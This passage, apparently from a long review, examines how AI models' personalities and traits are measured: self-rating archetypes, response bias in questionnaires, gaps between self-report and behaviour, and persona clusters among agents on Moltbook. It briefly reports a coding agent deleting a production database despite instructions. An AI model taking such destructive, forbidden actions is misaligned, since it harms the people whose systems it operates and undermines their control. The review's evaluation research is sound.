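Still, the names are useful. Few people will remember that a model scored 0.35 on Reactivity or produced 47,649 points of cognitive complexity, but "senior architect" is easy to remember and to mention in a meeting. Jeong intends the codes for quick comparison and publishes the scores for each part of each axis alongside them. This is a strength, because the code alone would not show that the Independent Qwen3 was the best at following formatting instructions. A name can do little harm as the title of a full profile, but people may pass on the name without the profile, as the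 catering student did when he remembered being "a bit of something or other".

Researchers can also give practical advice without labelling the models. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar found that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 18% less code than GPT-5.6 Sol, but with about 31% more issues per line. They suggest choosing between the two based on whether a team struggles more with the amount of code it has to review or with how closely it has to read each line.

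## What models say about themselves in questionnaires

Jeong's type codes and Sonar's job titles depend mainly on what models did in set tasks. It takes less work to give a model a personality questionnaire and score the answers as if a person had written them. Researchers have done this with tests of personality, values, morality and attitudes, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews the results at length. The answers are self-reports, meaning text that a model generates about itself in reply to a prompt, and they may not match how the same model behaves with a customer.

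### Heroes and angels

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite words, such as "orderly" and "chaotic", from 0 (fully the first word) to 100 (fully the second). Members of the public had already rated 2,000 fictional characters on the same pairs in an online quiz, so the researchers could find the characters whose ratings were closest to each model's self-ratings. GPT-5.0's closest matches included Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and Janet, the artificial assistant in *The Good Place*, while Qwen2.5-32B's included Macbeth.

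The researchers summarised the 464 ratings using six dimensions that earlier work had extracted from the character ratings. Together these account for about 75% of the variation among the characters. The largest, Fool to Hero, runs from weak, incompetent, lazy and stupid to powerful, capable, purposeful and intelligent. The next, Angel to Demon, runs from safe and virtuous to dangerous and corrupt. The other four are Traditionalist to Adventurer, Lone Wolf to Diva, Outcast to Sophisticate, and Brute to Geek.

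Each dimension is a list of 464 weights, one for each pair of words. To find a model's position, the researchers subtract 50 from each rating, divide by 100, multiply by the weight and add up the results. Suppose the Fool–Hero dimension used only two pairs, weak–powerful with a weight of 0.6 and stupid–intelligent with a weight of 0.8. A model that rates itself 80 and 90 gets 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.50. A model that rates itself 100 and 75 also gets 0.50, although it rates itself as more powerful and less intelligent. Any summary loses detail in this way, and much more is lost when six numbers replace 464.

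The archetype labels lose even more detail. The paper's "closed-source" group has 12 models, including DeepSeek V3, whose weights are in fact public. All 12 are labelled both Hero and Angel, so those two labels don't help tell them apart. Five have no other label, and the other seven are also labelled Traditionalist, Adventurer or Sophisticate. The paper is inconsistent about Grok 4's third label, which is Adventurer in one part and Sophisticate in another.

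The scores separate these models much better than the labels do. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both labelled Hero and Angel, but Gemini scored 3.91 towards Hero and 4.31 towards Angel, while Claude scored only 0.34 and 0.46, which is close to neutral on both dimensions.

A Hero and Angel is capable and harmless, which is roughly what every developer wants its model to be. Two annotators searched the developers' published documents for descriptions of their models, and the most common traits they found included being knowledgeable, competent and obedient. Nearly all the models also rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent. Prama and colleagues reasonably conclude that the ratings reflect how training has shaped the models' descriptions of themselves, and are not neutral measurements of character.

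The ten models in the open-source group gave weaker and stranger self-descriptions. Four matched no archetype, and the three Qwen2.5 models leaned towards both Fool and Demon. To check whether a model's ratings fitted together, the researchers predicted each one from the other 463, using how traits go together in fictional characters. Characters rated as introverted, for example, are usually also rated as reserved. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.76 to 0.87 in the closed group and below 0.5 in the open group. A high correlation means that the self-description is coherent, but it could still be flattering and false.

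GPT-5.0 ranks first among the 2,000 characters for the overall strength of its ratings. However, its ratings are single answers, while each character's score is an average of about 78 people's ratings, going by the quiz's total of 72 million. Averaging pulls scores towards the middle whenever people disagree, so the model's first place may not reflect a remarkable personality.

Prama and colleagues asked about each pair in a separate call and report no repeats. Their paper gives the temperature as 1.0 in its description of data collection, but as zero for the 12 closed models in its results. The ratings would vary somewhat from run to run at 1.0, but if the temperature was zero, getting the same ratings again would be little evidence of reliability, as with Jeong's type codes.

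Random variation is probably a minor problem for the six dimensions. The squared weights on each dimension add up to 1, so if every rating is off by a random 10 points or so, the model's position is off by only about 0.1. Ratings of individual words are less reliable. Qwen3-32B's most prominent self-ratings included both "genocidal" and "minds-own-business", but it rated each word only once, so we can't tell whether it would choose them again.

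Errors in a consistent direction are more serious because they don't average out. If a model leans 10 points towards the right-hand word in every pair, whatever the words are, its position moves by 0.1 times the sum of all 464 weights. The size of this shift depends on how evenly the heroic words are divided between left and right.

The study also did not measure how the 22 models behave. Prama and colleagues cite failures reported elsewhere, such as a coding agent running on Claude that deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. That incident shows that an agent can disobey its instructions, but not whether models that rate themselves as obedient disobey any less than models that don't. Testing that would require measuring self-ratings and behaviour in the same models.

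### Separating the trait from the response bias

Response bias is psychologists' term for a consistent tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. People show it as well as models, so many questionnaires include items that point in opposite directions. For neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" (a forward item) indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" (a reverse item) indicates less.

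Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such items to separate the trait from the bias. Let *F* be a respondent's average answer to the forward items, *R* the average answer to the reverse items, and *m* the midpoint of the scale. The trait moves *F* and *R* in opposite directions, whereas the bias moves both in the same direction. If the two effects simply add up, then *F* = trait + bias and *R* = 2*m* − trait + bias. Solving for each gives

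trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

On a five-point scale, the midpoint is 3. A respondent with *F* = 4 and *R* = 2 agrees with the statements about worrying and disagrees with the ones about keeping calm. The formulas give a trait of 4 and a bias of 0. A respondent with *F* = 4 and *R* = 4 agrees with both, which gives a trait of 3 and a bias of 1. The second respondent is at the midpoint for neuroticism but tends to agree with statements regardless of their content.

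An ordinary questionnaire score does not always distinguish them. Before averaging, the scorer flips the answers to reverse items, so that 4 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4. If a share *p* of the items are reverse items, the final score is trait + bias × (1 − 2*p*). The two respondents then get these scores:

| Share of reverse items | *F* = 4, *R* = 2 | *F* = 4, *R* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
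| A quarter | 4 | 3.5 |
| Half | 4 | 3 |
| All | 4 | 2 |

The first respondent always scores 4. The second looks neurotic, average or unusually calm, depending on which items the questionnaire's author included. If a type had a cut-off at 3.5, the second respondent's type would depend on the choice of items.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, asking each item in a new conversation at temperature zero, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. If respondents differ mainly in neuroticism, those who agree more with the statements about worrying should agree less with the ones about keeping calm, giving a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.82 among people but +0.68 among models, so models that agreed more with one set of statements also tended to agree more with the other.

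If we ignore random error, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between *F* and *R*. For neuroticism, this share is 84% among models and 9% among people. Across all five traits, it is 81–90% among models and 9–16% among people. Without the five models that gave the same number to every item, the share among models is still 78–87%.

These percentages describe the differences between models, not how much of any one model's answer is bias. Even small biases would produce high percentages if the models hardly differed in the trait, and the models' estimated traits did cluster near the midpoint. The percentages still matter to someone who wants to use a questionnaire to tell models apart, because most of the apparent differences would come from bias rather than the trait.

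The same problem can make a questionnaire look reliable, by raising its internal consistency. Suppose the trait varies between respondents with variance σ*ₜ*² and the bias with variance σ*ᵦ*². After the usual flipping, two items that point the same way share a covariance of σ*ₜ*² + σ*ᵦ*², because both the trait and the bias push them together. Two items that point in opposite ways share only σ*ₜ*² − σ*ᵦ*². In a long questionnaire, the average over all pairs of items is

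σ*ₜ*² + (1 − 2*p*)²σ*ᵦ*².

When a questionnaire has no reversed items, all of the bias counts as consistency. Reversing half the items cancels the bias, so only the trait is left.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues used 29 scales and tasks with different shares of reverse items, covering the Big Five and attitudes to risk. Among models, the correlation between the share of reverse items and the average agreement between items was −0.95, so apparent reliability depended almost entirely on that share. Scales with few or no reverse items had an internal consistency of 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good, but the items on balanced scales hardly agreed at all. Among people, the correlation was only −0.41, and answers to the items on balanced scales still agreed with each other.

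Tasks that measure what a model chooses can have the same problem. Some of the 29 were choice tasks, such as picking between two lotteries, and a model that prefers whichever option is labelled "B" will seem to prefer risk if B is always the riskier one. Such tasks need their own version of reverse items, with the risky option sometimes labelled A and sometimes B.

The result changed little when the researchers asked the questions differently. Across ten combinations of conditions, such as letting the model see earlier items or listing the options in reverse order, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. The models' trouble with words like "not" does not explain the result, because removing the reverse items with negations hardly changed it. A general tendency to agree does not explain it either, since some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. Each model's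 bias was fairly stable within the same questionnaire, so asking a similar set of items again would tend to produce the same wrong answer.

The finding is less certain for the most capable models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The other ten were proprietary models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. Their average bias was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. On two of the five personality traits, the proprietary models were no more biased than a typical person. Ten models are too few for separate statistical tests. Meyer and colleagues conclude that capability reduces the bias without eliminating it, which seems right for the models they tested.

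They also leave open whether models have stable dispositions that a better test could measure. Many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a model. A questionnaire written for people might therefore fail even if models do differ in ways that they could describe.

### Questions written for models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this possibility with 300 new items about things models actually do, such as refusing requests, hedging and adding disclaimers. One item reads, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The set had 240 statements to agree or disagree with, about half of them reverse items, and 60 descriptions of situations, each with four possible responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time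 in a new conversation.

Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements and found five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Together they used 100 of the statements. The same five appeared when he analysed the first 15 runs and the last 15 separately. They mostly reappeared when he left out each developer's models in turn, though verbosity changed a good deal without OpenAI's four models.

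This questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Internal consistency was at least 0.93 for every factor, and scores from the two halves of the runs correlated at 0.965 or more. Few human questionnaires come close to that, and Kolb's inventory doesn't. The comparison is slightly unfair to people, because their moods, memories and learning may change their answers between sittings, while a model starts every new conversation with the same weights.

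To test whether the self-reports were true, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five answers to each from every model, 2,500 in total. One request asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that invited strong opinions but didn't require them. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers on the five factors. Three AI models also rated all 2,500, though none rated answers from its own developer's models.

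| Factor | What a high score means | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
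| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so both groups of raters saw some of the same differences between models, which the models' self-reports mostly did not reflect.

Guardedness is the most informative case because its human ratings were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. An evaluator who used the questionnaire to find a model that seldom refuses would have done no better than chance.

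Verbosity was a partial exception. Self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.40, and errors in those ratings meant that even a perfect self-report could have reached only about 0.56. But the confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a correlation of this size. Self-reported verbosity was also only weakly correlated with how many words a model wrote (*r* = 0.12). Its correlation with how often a model offered to do more than the user had asked was somewhat stronger (*r* = 0.35).

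A study of 25 models cannot rule out a moderate relationship for any single factor. The interval for responsiveness, for example, extends to 0.46. Twenty requests may also be too few to elicit all the behaviour the statements describe. The average across the five factors is more reliable, and it is too low for the questionnaire to be a useful substitute for observing behaviour.

The 60 situation items make faulty ratings a less likely explanation. The same models answered these items and the statements, and both covered the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (average *r* = −0.07). A model's answers barely changed when the same items were repeated, but they changed a great deal when the
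question format was different. High retest reliability is therefore much weaker evidence of a stable tendency in a model than in a person.

Contreras also found that self-reports of responsiveness agreed better with the AI ratings (*r* = 0.53) than with the human ones (*r* = 0.18). The difference was only just statistically significant, without correction for multiple tests. Controlling for the length and formatting of the answers did not remove it. If the difference is real, a company that checked its models' self-reports only against AI judges could think they were accurate when human users would disagree. AI judges and the models they rate may have learned similar standards for how a good assistant sounds.

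### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Some results are more favourable to self-reports. Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues made the best-known case for giving human personality tests to models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They varied the prompts around each test and accepted a trait only if the answers passed every check of reliability and validity. According to Contreras's summary, they tested 18 models, and in the largest ones trained to follow instructions, trait scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with scores on established human tests of the same traits. Prompts that gave a model a different personality also changed the text it later wrote, in the expected direction.

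This does not really conflict with the studies above. Much of the variation in such work comes from giving one model different characters to play. A capable model told to be shy can answer two questionnaires as a shy person would, and the two scores will agree. Meyer and colleagues instead compared different models in their default state, with no assigned character for the answers to follow. So a questionnaire could be a good way to check whether a model has understood the character in its prompt but a poor way to tell two models apart.

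Playing a character in a questionnaire may not carry over to other tasks, though. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with personality questionnaires and five behavioural tasks adapted from psychology. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on sycophancy, measured by whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed.

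Without assigned characters, the questionnaires did not predict much either. Only about 24% of the relationships between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its relationships in the human direction. Training models to follow instructions had made their self-reports more stable, so training can evidently make self-descriptions steadier without making them more accurate.

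The Big Five may be too broad to predict what a model does in a given task. Even in people, they rarely correlate above about 0.20 with specific behaviours. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared them with questions about the behaviour being tested. A Big Five item might be about whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a specific item is about whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game. In people, such specific intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

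They tested 11 models on four tasks. For each model, they varied the temperature, the system prompt and other settings, and calculated whether the settings that changed its self-report also changed its behaviour. They did this once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, and once in separate conversations. These are the correlations for the specific question that best suited each task:

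| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted the first three behaviours about as well as they do in people. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, with correlations of no more than 0.07. This is good evidence that some of the earlier failures came from questions that were too general.

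The sycophancy result shows why measuring behaviour in the same conversation as the questionnaire is a generous test of self-reports. When the questionnaire was not in the conversation, the correlation between self-reported and actual sycophancy disappeared. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar between the two arrangements (*r* = 0.59), but their behaviour did not (*r* = −0.02). The questionnaire seems to have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because a model that has just discussed a way of acting tends to adopt it. A deployed model's conversation with a customer will not usually include a questionnaire about sycophancy.

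The correlation between self-reports and behaviour stayed stronger for honesty, so self-reports are not always worthless. However, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across all tasks combined in separate conversations. The researchers also gave models detailed characters to play, to see whether a firmer identity would help. This made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the correlation in any model that had lost it, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

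The negative figures for implicit bias mean that when a model stated a stronger intention to treat social groups equally, it tended to produce more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. But an employer could not rely on the self-reports without knowing in advance which to believe and which to reverse.

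All these correlations also describe changes within one model. When a change of settings makes Claude 4.5 Haiku describe itself as more honest, the model usually behaves more honestly too. This does not show that models with high honesty scores are more honest than models with low ones, which Contreras tested and which someone choosing between models would want to know.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models in this way. They turned questionnaire statements into claims about the advice a model gives, for example that it recommends seeing things from the other person's point of view. For each claim, they wrote realistic dilemmas with two possible actions, one that fitted the claim and one that went against it. The models answered in their own words but had to recommend one action. The comparison used only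 dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human respondents agreed, to avoid those with an obviously right answer.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence against the self-reports than it seems, because a score of 3 out of 7 has no exact equivalent in a percentage of dilemmas. A model could recommend the impulsive action in 55% of dilemmas and still be the most cautious of the 25. More importantly, the self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked against each other, even though each dilemma came directly from a statement in the questionnaire.

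Evaluators like questionnaires because they are cheap, but observing behaviour doesn't have to cost much more. In Contreras's study, each model gave 9,000 answers to the questionnaire and only 100 to the ordinary requests. Each person who rated the answers to the ordinary requests received $2.50, for a total of about $380 across all 25 models. Their ratings were rather unreliable, with a reliability of 0.31 for the two weakest factors. Nine times as many ratings of the same quality would cost about $3,400 and raise that figure to about 0.8, according to the formula used earlier for repeated sittings of Kolb's inventory.

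## Five personas found in posts by AI agents

Besides answering questionnaires about themselves, AI agents write a great deal that no researcher asked for. Much of it is on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and looks like Reddit. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person registers an agent, usually with a system prompt or persona file that sets its interests and manner. The agent then checks the site on a schedule, posting and commenting without a person approving each message.

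Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, sorted a sample of these posts into five persona types.

### From posts to personas

Amin and colleagues collected 41,300 posts on 5 February 2026, about a tenth of those on the site. They kept only the title and text of each post, removed common words such as "the", and discarded posts with fewer than ten words left. They do not report how many posts remained.

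A small language model called MiniLM then turned each post into a list of 384 numbers, known as an embedding. Posts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. A clustering algorithm used these embeddings to divide the posts into five groups.

Software retrieved the most relevant passages for each cluster, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used them to write a description of a persona. A separate prompt added a biography, which designers often include in personas that represent groups of customers.

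| Persona | Main concerns | Added biography |
|---|---|---|
| Degen Trader | Short-term gains from frequent trades | Man, 34, crypto trader in Berlin |
| Self-Modder | Improving and benchmarking systems | Non-binary, 31, machine-learning engineer in Helsinki |
| Chaos Agent | Probing systems for weaknesses | Non-binary, 29, nomadic digital activist |
| Loyal Companion | Holding groups together, settling conflicts | Man, 36, community manager in Toronto |
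| Existentialist | Meaning and philosophical discussion | Woman, 41, writer in Paris |

The biographies make the personas vivid, but an AI agent has no age for a clustering algorithm to discover.

The procedure also scored the set of personas on a diversity index from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). If the score was below 0.6, the software revised the prompts and generated the personas again until they passed. The final score of 0.68 is therefore poor evidence that the agents themselves are diverse.

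### K-means and the silhouette score

The clustering algorithm was k-means, which requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, *k*. It starts with *k* centres, often picked at random, and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until no point changes cluster.

Suppose six posts are each described by one number: 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. We ask for two clusters and start with centres at 0 and 1. At first, only the post at 0 joins the first centre. The other five join the second, which moves to their average, 4.8. The posts at 1 and 2 are now closer to the first centre, so they switch. The centres move to the new averages, 1 and 7, and no posts switch after that.

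The silhouette score, mentioned earlier for human personality clusters, is an average over all the posts. For each post, let *a* be its average distance from the other posts in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance from the posts in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

The value of *s* is close to 1 for a post deep inside a tight cluster, 0 for one on the border, and negative for one closer to another cluster. For the post at 2, *a* is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and *b* is (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5, so *s* is 0.70. The posts at 0 and 1 score 0.79 and 0.83, and the other cluster is a mirror image, so the average is 0.77. Using three clusters would split one of these two and lower the average to about 0.45, so an analyst would choose two.

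Amin and colleagues tried every number of clusters from three to eight. Five gave the highest average silhouette, 0.624, which is a reasonable basis for preferring five clusters to four or six. But they could not have used it to conclude that there were no types, because calculating *b*, and therefore the score, requires at least two clusters.

Data without gaps can also have a fairly high silhouette. If we spread thousands of points evenly along a line and cut it in half, the average silhouette is about 0.63. But the Moltbook clusters are in 384 dimensions, where an even cloud of points would score much lower, so the posts probably do form clumps. Amin and colleagues did not compare them with a null model of the kind used for human personality clusters.

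Duplicate posts and automated commands could explain some of the clustering. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), 34.1% of messages in the site's first days were exact duplicates. Identical posts have zero distance between them, which raises the silhouette score, and Amin and colleagues do not mention removing them. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that 62.8% of posts in the first two months were commands for creating or registering digital tokens, most of them short strings of code. The ten-word minimum may have removed these commands, and the largest surge in them came after 5 February, so their effect on the five clusters is unknown.

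A typology can have a very high silhouette score and still be unhelpful. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) applied k-means to 90,704 Moltbook agents, using measures of their position in the network of replies and mentions. Six clusters gave a silhouette score of 0.914, but one cluster contained 93.5% of the agents, nearly all of them barely active, and another contained a single agent. They acknowledge that the large inactive cluster inflated the score.

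### What the similarity test can detect

The main validity test for the five personas compared their descriptions with the posts. The descriptions contained 62 attributes, such as a goal or a frustration. Amin and colleagues calculated how similar each attribute was to posts in its own cluster and to posts in the other clusters. Similarity averaged 0.71 for an attribute's own cluster and 0.35 for the others. Every attribute reached the threshold of 0.65 for its own cluster, and none did for another. Amin and colleagues report an effect size of 2.20, although their averages and standard deviations imply at least 5. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but the attributes were clearly more similar to posts in their own cluster.

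The test was very likely to pass because K-means had grouped posts with similar embeddings, and GPT-4o had written each persona from posts in one cluster. A good summary of posts about trading, for example, should resemble those posts more than posts about philosophy.

If the same method were applied to one person who writes about baking on weekdays and football at weekends, k-means could easily find two clusters, and a language model could describe them as "the Baker" and "the Fan". Each description would closely resemble its own cluster and not the other, so both personas would pass the test, even though one person wrote everything. The test can show that the clusters differ in wording and that the descriptions reflect the difference, but not that different agents wrote them.

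Another weakness, identified by Amin and colleagues, is that similarity reflects a text's topic better than its stance. A persona described as cautious would therefore match posts that discuss caution at length, even posts that argue against it.

They also had five chatbots, none of them Moltbook agents, play the personas in a nine-round discussion of whether agents should act without permission. Matching each message to the most similar persona description identified the right persona for 33 of 44 messages, compared with about 9 expected by chance. It was right for only three of the Existentialist's nine messages. But each chatbot had its persona's profile in its instructions, so the exercise tests whether a model can keep to a role.

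Amin and colleagues conclude that their method can "represent and preserve behavioral diversity in AI agent populations", and they repeatedly call the clusters agent types. But they also call the discussion illustrative, and say they do not know whether the five types would appear on other platforms or in a larger sample from Moltbook. They add that another language model might write different personas from the same posts.

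### Posts are not agents

The larger problem with calling the clusters "agent types" is that Amin and colleagues clustered posts rather than agents. They left usernames out of the clustering, so the algorithm had no information about which posts came from the same agent, and they do not report how many agents contributed to each cluster.

A cluster of posts can come from very few accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) grouped more than 3,000 malicious Moltbook posts by meaning. The largest cluster, an automated trading scam, made up about 6% of them and came from just two users. A smaller cluster of cryptocurrency scam links came from 112 users. Only the smaller cluster could describe a sizeable group of agents.

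One agent may also belong in several clusters. Goyal and colleagues studied 5,042 agents in five communities, on consciousness, philosophy, trading, technology and personal confessions. Of these agents, 33.8% had contributed to at least two communities, compared with 0.5% of authors in the matching Reddit communities. About 42% of the agents had contributed only once, so they could not have appeared in two communities. Among the agents that had contributed more than once, roughly 58% had contributed to at least two.

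This differs from the share of agents whose posts would fall into two of the five clusters, because an agent can write the same sort of post everywhere. The Moltbook community a post appears in is also a poor indicator of its topic. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that 92.5% of the communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. Amin and colleagues had the usernames in a separate file, so they could have counted directly how many agents had posts in more than one cluster.

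They did not check later posts either. Other studies suggest that agents do have some lasting tendencies. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 50 agents had written a text. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for texts by 50 Reddit users, and a large gap remained when every author supplied the same number of texts.

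But an agent can have a recognisable voice without belonging to a type. When Goyal and colleagues plotted agents by average writing style, most were in one dense central mass and some were scattered far outside it. This looks more like a continuum with outliers than five separate groups, although a two-dimensional plot of eight style measures could hide some structure.

To test whether the types last, researchers could assign each agent to a cluster using its early posts, then check whether its later posts fall into the same cluster. On Moltbook, they would have trouble finding enough agents that stayed active. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had become inactive at least two days before the 40-day study ended. Some accounts may also not reflect an agent's own behaviour. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate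 autonomous agents from human-operated ones, and its estimate of the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% depending on the period.

### Model, instructions or topic

Even if an agent stayed in one cluster, we would not know whether the cause was the model's training, the owner's instructions or the subject the agent writes about. Instructions can move agents between clusters. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents competed for a limited shared resource, and k-means sorted 154 of them into three behavioural clusters. Of the agents prompted to be optimists, 73% fell into the cluster marked by requesting too much, as did 74% of those prompted to be trend-followers.

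The public Moltbook archive that Yee and Koh used does not record which model runs each agent, so researchers cannot use it to separate the effects of the model from those of the instructions. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) therefore built a simulated network in which they controlled both, described in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They used five open models from different developers, each with 20 to 32 billion weights, and based the personas on real Moltbook agents. Each persona consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five old posts, all placed in the system prompt.

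Each simulation had 20 to 40 agents running on two to four of the models. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the models across simulations so that the same persona ran on different ones. The 214 simulations produced 145,090 posts and comments.

A classifier using word and character frequencies was 92% accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a text, and still 90% accurate on personas it had not seen in training. A similar classifier was 32.6% accurate at identifying which of 43 personas the model had been given.

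These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing would be right about 20% of the time for models and 2.3% for personas. Roytburg and Ippolito point out that 32.6% is 14 times chance. That multiple favours personas, because with five models even a perfect classifier would reach only five times chance. Another measure is the share of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy that each classifier closed, which was about 90% for models and 31% for personas. By this measure, the model leaves the clearer mark on a single text, though the persona's is far from negligible.

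The result changes when the classifier can read all of an agent's posts together, and it depends heavily on how the text is turned into numbers:

| Representation of the text | Model identified | Persona identified |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 80% | 73% |
| Embedding designed to capture style | 76% | 22% |
| General embedding (Gemma) | 79% | 83% |
| General embedding (MPNet) | 72% | 76% |

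The classifier identifies the model about as well with an embedding designed for style as with a general one, but it is much worse at identifying the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that models differ mainly in style and personas mainly in topic.

Amin and colleagues used MiniLM, which is also a general embedding. The five Moltbook clusters therefore probably reflect what the posts are about more than which model wrote them, as names like Degen Trader and Existentialist suggest. This is an inference from a different task, classification, and a classifier can learn to use small differences that k-means would ignore. General embeddings also retain plenty of information about which model wrote a text.

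A different representation might have produced clusters of models instead. Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the word and character frequencies of all the texts for each pairing of model and persona, then found the other pairing most similar to it. In 92% of cases, the closest match was the same model playing a different persona. GLM-4, for example, often used phrases such as "resonates deeply" and "beautifully captures". An analyst who did not know which model wrote them could easily take these for the voice of a Loyal Companion.

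The experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the topic, because the old posts in each system prompt showed the agent both how to write and what to write about. Separating them would require each persona to write about every topic. The personas were also brief, and a longer persona file might have a stronger effect. The strength of the effect also depends on the model. Classifiers trained on one model's texts at a time identified the persona correctly between 22% of the time for Qwen and 51% for Gemma.

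Roytburg and Ippolito also measured whether knowing an agent's model or persona helped predict how many comments its posts would attract. Considered separately, the model explained 9.6% of the variation and the persona 5.7%. When the prediction already included post length and 29 measures of word use, the model and persona added almost nothing, explaining another 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points respectively.

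## Six behavioural factors measured across 80 models

Roytburg and Ippolito found that a model leaves a recognisable mark on its text even when it plays different personas, but all their agents had the same job, writing posts and comments. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models keep some of their differences from one task to another. The researchers collected 345,667 recorded runs by AI agents and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models.

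### From recorded runs to features

A recorded run contains what an agent wrote and did at each step of one task, and the results of its commands. The runs come from 21 public benchmarks and cover 12 kinds of task, such as software engineering, web browsing and customer dialogue. They involve 50 harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results, so two agents with the same model but different harnesses can work quite differently.

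Zhao and colleagues removed runs that were too short or incomplete, and models with runs on only one kind of task. They took at most 30 runs from each remaining combination of model, task and harness. All of the runs are tests rather than ordinary use, though the paper describes them as "in the wild". About 51% of the analysed runs come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives agents command-line tasks.

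They then described every run with 318 features. 107 come from LIWC-22, a program that mostly calculates the percentage of words in categories such as pronouns, negations and polite words. The other 211 record how often each kind of action, such as planning, reasoning or executing, occurs, at what stage of the run, and what tends to follow it. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, identified these actions by reading each step and labelling up to three short quotes from it.

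The action labels are a weak point because GPT-OSS-120B had low agreement with a person who labelled 56 of the same steps (kappa = 0.30). GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, while the person found them in 11 and 8. Random mistakes should largely average out over the 947,383 steps in the study, but consistent ones will not. If GPT-OSS-120B wrongly labels a phrase such as "let me" as planning, models that use the phrase often will appear to plan more than they do.

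### Removing the effects of task and software

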